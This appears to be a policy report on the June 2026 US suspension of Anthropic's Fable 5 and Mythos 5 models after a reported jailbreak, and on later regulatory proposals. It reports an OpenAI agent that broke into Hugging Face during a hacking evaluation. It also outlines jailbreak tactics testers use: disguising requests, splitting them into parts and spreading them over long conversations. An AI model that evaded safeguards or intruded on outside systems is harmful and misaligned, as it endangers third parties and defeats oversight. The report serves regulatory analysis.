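# Regulatory options after a government suspension of frontier AI models: pre-launch evaluation, post-launch monitoring, disclosure standards and appeals

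## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, and it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Bloomberg called the order the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations, in a report carried by News Times (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

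A suspension is a government order that stops some or all users from accessing a model already in use. Governments can also test a model before launch, monitor its use afterwards, require developers and agencies to share what they know about a fault, or order a repair by a fixed date while the model stays in use. A law can give the developer a right of appeal. Little of this existed in binding form in the United States in June 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June telling agencies to set up a voluntary review of new models, but they had until August to do so, according to Axios in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Five senators later called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

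### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two versions of one such model with different safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. The danger at issue in June was hacking. Anthropic claimed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. It released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the general public.

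Keeping the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 out of public hands therefore depended on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and searched past usage for patterns of misuse. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well as the harmful ones, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The margin matters for the dispute that followed because a user can get past a classifier with a request that is harmless but falls within the margin.

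A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though earlier that month it had said somebody probably would eventually. It regards narrow jailbreaks as unavoidable for every developer. This view suits a company whose model has just failed a test, but people outside Anthropic hold it too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, called a jailbreak-proof model unattainable in practice for now, and doubted that useful frontier models could exist under a regime that required one.

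### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to several unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials had told Anthropic to expect the release to be the first test case for the new executive order. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved its deployment, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That claim rests on this one anonymous source.

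On Friday 12 June officials phoned Anthropic about a jailbreak of Fable 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg and Reuters later saw copies. Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before it provided Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He relied on export controls, which the Commerce Department normally applies to goods and technology leaving the country.

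The order's reach depended largely on the phrase "foreign person." *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) explains that the export regulations define it to include every individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with entities incorporated elsewhere. The order could therefore cover a foreign engineer working in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin, and it did cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Blocking connections from other countries would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality at once, under threat of prosecution for mistakes. The company said it could not do so in real time. By 10 pm, both models were offline worldwide (Fortune, 2026), while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

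Reddie suggested in passing that a total shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically, because it let every customer see the disruption the order caused. He may be right, but the practical explanation does not depend on this. The five senators accepted the practical explanation in their summary of events, but their wording follows Anthropic's so closely that it adds little independent support.

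On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Talks began the next day, when Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

The government first eased the suspension on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. An annex to the letter listed the partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The permission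 also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were. For four days, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the version with more remained suspended. The difference was that the government could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI held back the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and instead offered it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

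Lutnick ended the controls on Tuesday 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." He referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models might reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier against the reported bypass and made several promises to cooperate. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

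### Two accounts of 12 June

Both sides agree that the affair began with an outside report of a jailbreak. Anthropic said on 30 June that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners and a large cloud provider. Reddie wrote that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokesperson told Fox Business only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. It is less clear whether Amazon was alone. Fox Business reported that five other companies had found a workaround, and Semafor also mentioned warnings from "other companies", but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

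The fullest public version of the government's case came from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI. In a post on X on 13 June, which the blog adendum2 (2026) copied, he wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted, Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that Anthropic's reaction conflicted with its reputation for safety. Sacks said this account was what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so his post is second-hand on the point in dispute.

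The word "recklessness" comes from an unnamed senior official who spoke to Fox Business and complained less about the jailbreak than about Anthropic's response to it. According to the official, the company did not take the request for a fix seriously, claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat, and lost the government's trust. Officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply.

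Anthropic disputed nearly every part of this. In a statement on the evening of 12 June, it said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found the results minor and achievable with other public models. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every launch. A source close to the company told Fox Business that there had been no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had ever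 refused to fix anything.

The two accounts of the refusal may conflict less than they appear to. Sacks described a choice between a fix and a withdrawal. Bove, citing Politico, wrote that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. If Anthropic declined to withdraw its flagship product within 90 minutes because it found the description it was given too thin to act on, it could sincerely say that it never refused a fix, and the official could sincerely report a refusal. This is a guess, but it fits both sides' statements better than the assumption that one of them invented its story. President Trump's remarks do not support the charge of recklessness. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that a week after the order he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and Amodei had responded very quickly.

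Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter differed on whether it gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for them, while Reuters wrote that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models. Harvard Law Review's description reconciles the two accounts. It says Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence but did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic's phrase "verbal evidence" refers only to what the government gave the company. By the same evening, Anthropic had also read a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

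The severity of the bypass is the hardest point to settle from public statements. Fox Business, apparently citing officials, reported that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said after two weeks of joint review that it exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5 and reached only into the safety margin. Among officials, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, came closest to answering on the record. Before a House committee in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier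 models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although a strong safeguard can still have a flaw.

Another explanation for the suspension was that a China-linked group might reach Mythos 5 through the exploit. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treated this as unconfirmed because it rested on anonymous sources. Another was that the government was taking revenge on Anthropic. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied any connection. Reece thought the denial could be true but that mutual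 mistrust must have played some part, and it seems hard to conclude more than that.

### What the episode left without a rule

The settlement does not prevent another suspension. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Members of Congress had already begun to ask what rules would govern the next case. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, Representative Liccardo's office, 2026), and the five senators followed on 3 August. Their letters raise five main questions: who may stop a model, on what evidence, how widely, for how long, and with what recourse. The rest of this report is organized around these questions. It gives the most space to evidence because a regulator has to gather it before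 and after launch, grade it and share it.

In June, one department acted by private letter. Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The House members wanted to know which official could decide to restore access.

The senators asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether officials had tested comparable models from other developers against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the concern and had a chance to fix the fault before it received the order. They wanted to know how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a repairable weakness, and a capability too dangerous to leave in use.

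The order went well beyond the reported fault, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. It also cut off access to Mythos 5 for partners Anthropic had selected for defensive work, and its nationality test shut out American users whom Lutnick had not named. The list of 26 June showed that the department could set narrower restrictions once it had two weeks to do so.

On 12 June, Lutnick set no end date for the controls and published no test for lifting them. After he lifted them, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was unclear what technical or policy changes had met the department's concerns. Anthropic described its new classifier that same day, but the next developer cannot learn from a company's description of its own fix what standard the fix had to meet.

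Recourse was the least developed part of the process. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic restored access through private negotiations. The senators asked the administration to set out, within 30 days, a procedure that included notice to the company, an opportunity to respond with technical evidence, protection for confidential business information, deadlines for decisions, separate standards for emergencies, and some form of reconsideration or appeal.

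## Which legal powers exist and which models they cover

Lutnick could stop two models with one letter because export-control law already gave his department the means. Congress had passed no law written for frontier models, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI. Anyone drafting a replacement for the June letter has to choose a legal basis, an agency to hold the power, and a coverage test, the rule that decides which models the law applies to.

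### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the President to control exports of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department exercises most of that authority through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau normally publishes rules listing the items and destinations for which exporters need a licence. Its regulations also allow it to tell a single person or company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach a prohibited user, such as a foreign military intelligence service. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and it binds the recipient on receipt. The bureau does not have to publish the letter or invite comment first, because the 2018 Act exempts such decisions from most ordinary administrative procedure law.

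These letters suit hardware because a chip maker knows its buyers and can hold back a shipment. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it had received one requiring licences to sell its most advanced chips to China and Russia. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, called the letter to Anthropic the first direct use of export controls on model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* claims more narrowly that it was the first known use against a particular frontier model. The narrower claim is safer because in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, although the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

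However, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back. Whether that counts as an export is debatable, since the Commerce Department said in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. The Institute for Law & AI described the government's existing powers as legally questionable, designed without anything like frontier AI in mind, and lacking due process for the company.

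Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A laboratory can comply by controlling who enters the building. Compliance is harder for a model provider because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, its users include many people who never log in to its website. Other companies build the model into sales software, coding tools and autonomous agents. A foreign engineer at one of those companies could have used Fable 5 without an Anthropic account, so even a perfect nationality check on Anthropic's account holders would have missed her.

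The power also does not match the fault. A licence requirement controls who receives a product, but the reported bypass worked for anyone who knew it, so an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign spy. The requirement also gives the department no direct way to order a repair. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for an intermediate option.

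Export controls have the advantage that they already exist and work within hours. President Trump said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The June suspension supports his claim if the only aim is to stop a model quickly. But an "is informed" letter applies to whatever item the government names, with no coverage test, so a developer cannot know beforehand whether its model is at risk of one.

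### The alternatives and who would run them

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June relies on developers' cooperation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then offer the government early access. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the purpose as an "early look" at powerful models.

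The order also includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick still imposed a licence requirement, so developers could not rely on the disclaimer as a promise that they would not need a licence. The requirement is legally compatible with the order because the disclaimer limits only that section and Lutnick took his power from a statute.

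In Congress, the most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license private auditors. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that this would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on that ground. Lutnick's June letter relied on a different ground, the risk of military intelligence use, so on a plain reading the government could send the same letter again after the Act passed.

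Two other House bills would give the power to other agencies. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the NSA examine the most powerful models before release, as Mills reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

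Each agency would bring different strengths. The NSA probably understands hacking better than any civilian body, but it works in secret and has little experience regulating companies. Homeland Security has long experience with emergencies and includes CISA, which defends civilian networks, but it has no equivalent of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models. Commerce also promotes American business, and a department that both promotes and regulates an industry may act too gently for years and then too abruptly.

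The Senate has not agreed on a text. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a requirement that developers take reasonable precautions. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof and send government auditors, but could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee from January, has published six principles. According to the National Law Review, they include enforceable safety standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI.

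Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. One is an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in the House in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The other is part of Senator Mark Warner's July policy framework and would have NIST lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Warner would also prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls, the only one of these ideas aimed at the people who make jailbreaks.

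| Measure | Agency | Models or developers covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Whatever the letter names | Power remains; June letter withdrawn |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA designates models | Models above a classified benchmark of hacking ability | In force; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte, Trahan) | Commerce | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties by revenue and spending | In House committees; Trahan summarized a revision on 19 November |
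| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | NSA | "Most powerful" models | Introduced 18 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu, Moran) | Homeland Security | More than $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in prior-year revenue | In House Homeland Security Committee |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | No statutory text | No statutory text | Outline |
| Cantwell framework | NIST would develop standards | No statutory text | Six principles |
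| EU AI Act | European Commission (AI Office) | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | In force |
| California SB 53 | State authorities | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | Large frontier developers, on a test close to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
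| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | Frontier developers | Enacted July 2026; disclosure duties start 1 January 2027 |

Only the European and American state laws in the table bind developers through rules published in advance. California's law was already in force on 12 June, but it relies on publication, incident reports and fines, and does not let the state switch off a model. The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January.

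### Which models each test catches

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on what they want from frontier developers but disagree on definitions and scope, issues that have often blocked legislation. The coverage tests in use or under discussion measure computing power, cost, money earned or spent, and capability.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and know in advance which duties will apply. The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it also covers models trained with less compute. Under the European Act, exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that does.

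But compute measures only an input, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today to reach some dangerous level of hacking skill, and better methods halve that requirement each year. After one year, a developer could reach the same level without exceeding 10²⁶. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention the compute used to train the large model.

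The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but it allows her only to raise them. Raising them would help if ordinary commercial models grew past 10²⁶ and were harmless by the standards of the day. It would not help with a dangerous model that needed less compute, which better algorithms make possible. A one-word amendment would let her move the thresholds in either direction.

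The Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars, at US cloud prices. On rough assumptions about chip performance and price, its cost test is somewhat stricter than the American compute tests. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 percent of that and pays $2.50 an hour for each chip, 10²⁶ operations cost about $175 million, and $100 million buys a little under 6 × 10²⁵. But as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so models of a given size would gradually fall outside the bill without anyone deciding to exempt them.

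Revenue tests keep duties off universities and small firms that could not afford them. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act defined a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The July bill instead uses both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, and a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. This covers a company that spends heavily before it sells much, but not one that sells nothing. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $5 billion on a secret research model and remain in the lowest tier, where it would have to publish a report on any model it deployed and report serious incidents, but would face no audit.

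The Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick acted, so unless the bill treats successive Claude models as one system, it would not have covered the model that the government suspended. The same goes for any new flagship in its first months, when users are most likely to discover faults that the developer missed.

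The executive order's test measures capability directly, which is what matters to a regulator. A model that is good enough at hacking meets the test, whatever its size. But the test covers only hacking, so it could miss a model that gave dangerous help with biology. The benchmark is also classified, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test but also keeps them from knowing the threshold. Participation is voluntary, so the government may never test the models of developers that decline.

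A capability test is only possible once a model exists, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. A compute test avoids both problems but is a poor measure of danger. It makes sense to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must allow testing, then a capability test to decide which models need strict safeguards. The European Act comes closest to this approach. None of the American measures in the table combines the two tests to decide what it covers, although the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to set their own capability thresholds.

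### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", as quoted in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It started inside OpenAI, during an evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and involved an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure.

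Their bill may not cover the break-in. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The break-in began in a structured test of a model that nobody outside the company could buy. An unreleased model would presumably fail the revenue test too.

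Exempting tests makes sense because evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and developers would have a motive to test less thoroughly if every success counted as an incident. But once an agent enters a computer whose owner never agreed to take part, that owner suffers the same harm whether the agent came from a product or an experiment. The exemption should therefore cover only effects confined to the test environment. Lieu and Moran could narrow it this way, but they would also have to extend the bill to models in internal use.

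The FRONTIER Act covers this case better. It applies to developers once they start training a large enough model, and Commerce could restrict internal use as well as deployment. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, and its only exception for testing is when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. So OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary would have had to argue that the next escape might cause that much harm.

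Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine models before release, but an accident during development could easily happen before that examination. The executive order lets developers volunteer models that are still under development. California's law already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than a model's escape.

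Another bill, proposed in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban "superintelligence" and define it by behaviour. Crowell & Moring say the criteria include the ability to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had just shown the first ability. If one criterion were enough, the ban would cover models that few people would call superintelligent.

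### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every request passed through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies that users have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards by further training. An order to stop offering the model would only slow its spread.

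Several of the measures above fail for this reason. Export regulations generally do not apply to software that its maker has already published, so a letter like Lutnick's would have little effect. Crowell & Moring report that the Kill Switch Act would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems, which is impossible for copies on other people's machines. The bill might not cover such a model anyway, because its revenue test is based on what an operator earns from offering the system, and the developer of a free model may earn little from it directly.

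The FRONTIER Act takes a more promising approach by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that had offered a model only as a hosted service would have to issue a new public report on its capabilities and risks before publishing the weights, while the report can still make a difference. However, the bill does not require anyone's approval for the release. In an emergency the Secretary could stop the developer from distributing the model further, but the orders described in the summary apply to the developer's actions and would not obviously cover anyone who had already downloaded it.

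Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. A Chinese company that publishes a model from China may meet the bill's definition of a frontier developer, which includes foreign commerce, but an American regulator could do little to make it comply. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese open-weight models. This would protect government systems, but everyone else could still download the models, including people who wanted to use them for an attack. A rule that takes effect only after release comes too late for open weights, and one that applies before release works only on developers within the government's reach.

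### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law. A federal AI law could set a floor, which would let states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. Preemption is the part of the FRONTIER Act that has most divided its potential supporters.

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

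The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas that the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws would survive, but the official summary says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. If the sponsors want to displace those laws, they should say so in the bill, or the courts will spend years deciding whether it does.

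Supporters of a ceiling argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state and should have one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised "uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. There is a patchwork for AI in general, with Mills counting 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March. It is much smaller for frontier safety, where the summary names three state laws and calls them closely related. A company that can train a frontier model can probably manage three similar reports.

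The better argument for uniformity is that state and federal orders could conflict. If California ordered a developer to disclose a weakness and a federal agency ordered it to keep the weakness secret, the developer could not obey both. But Congress could solve this by preempting state rules only where they conflict with a federal one, leaving states free to set stricter rules elsewhere.

Supporters of a federal floor point out that the states acted while Congress did not. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators in September not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Public Knowledge signed the letter, but it also backs a bill that, as introduced, does not meet that demand. The two positions are consistent if the group sees the bill as better than no federal law and hopes to amend it.

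The case for a floor is stronger because the thresholds can only be raised. If a smaller model became dangerous, the Under Secretary could not extend the Act to its developer, and the July preemption clause appears to stop states from filling the gap, so Congress would have to legislate again. A ceiling would be much easier to defend if the federal regulator could adjust which developers the Act covers.

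Trahan has since changed her position. The proposal she summarized on 19 November would keep state laws that protect more than the federal one and preempt those that protect less, although Broadband Breakfast found no bill text a week later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. Her version will need a way to compare laws. For example, it is unclear whether a state law protects more or less than the federal rule if it requires faster incident reports but exempts more companies. Comparing laws one duty at a time would avoid some disputes over this.

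Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a testing bill that sets a floor. One version discussed in the Senate talks would have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. November's elections weakened the supporters of that approach. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate, and the National Law Review now considers congressional preemption far less likely. Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. The National Law Review therefore expects state laws to remain the baseline for compliance, and advises companies not to stop preparing for them in the hope that Congress will step in.

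## Testing a model before launch

Pre-launch evaluation is a regulator's first chance to find faults in a model covered by a rule. Testers measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. The large developers already run these tests themselves. Governments have to decide what outside testers should add, how long they may take, and whether the developer must wait for their conclusions before launching.

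### From notice to launch decision

An outside evaluation starts when the developer notifies the agency that a new model is coming. Officials have to decide whether their rules cover the model and reserve specialists and computer time for the test. Early notice takes almost no effort, and without it the agency spends the first days of a fixed review period looking for people to run the test.

Testers need access to the model, ideally both without safeguards, to see what it can do, and with the safeguards it will have at launch. Testers who have only the version with safeguards cannot tell whether the model failed at a task or refused it. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

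The model can be tested on the developer's computers or the government's. If the test runs on the developer's computers, company engineers may see the questions, which is a problem if they are classified. If the government takes a copy of the model, it needs enough specialized chips to run it, and foreign spies have another place to steal it from.

In capability tests, testers ask the unprotected model to do tasks such as finding a weakness in software and writing a program to exploit it. They compare its results with those of human experts and older models. The outcome depends heavily on how much computing the testers use. If a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A criminal can also try 100 times, so an agency with a small computing budget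 will underestimate the danger.

Testers then turn the safeguards back on and try to get past them. They may disguise a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or spread it over a long conversation. The developer has to decide whether its system for banning suspicious accounts should apply to the testers. Switching it off gives testers more chances to find flaws in the classifiers, while leaving it on better matches the conditions a real attacker would face.

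The agency sends its findings to the developer, in enough detail for engineers to reproduce any fault. The review period also has to leave time for a repair. In June, 18 days passed between Lutnick's order and his decision to withdraw it. At that pace, a developer could get a repair accepted within a 30-day review only if testers found the fault in the first 12 days. The proposals differ most over who should then decide whether the model launches.

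The steps need different resources, roughly as follows.

| Step | Staff | Computing | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A few case officers | Enough to run a coverage benchmark | Needed if the threshold is classified |
| Access | Security engineers | Chips to run the model, if the agency hosts it | Depends on where the model runs |
| Capability tests | Specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry | The most: many long attempts at each task | Needed for classified benchmarks and some weapons questions |
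| Attacks on safeguards | Skilled and stubborn jailbreakers | Modest | Mostly unnecessary |
| Findings | The testers, plus the developer's engineers | A little, to confirm results | Needed on both sides if the evidence is classified |
| Launch decision | Senior officials or company managers | None | Needed if the findings are classified |

### The agencies that test

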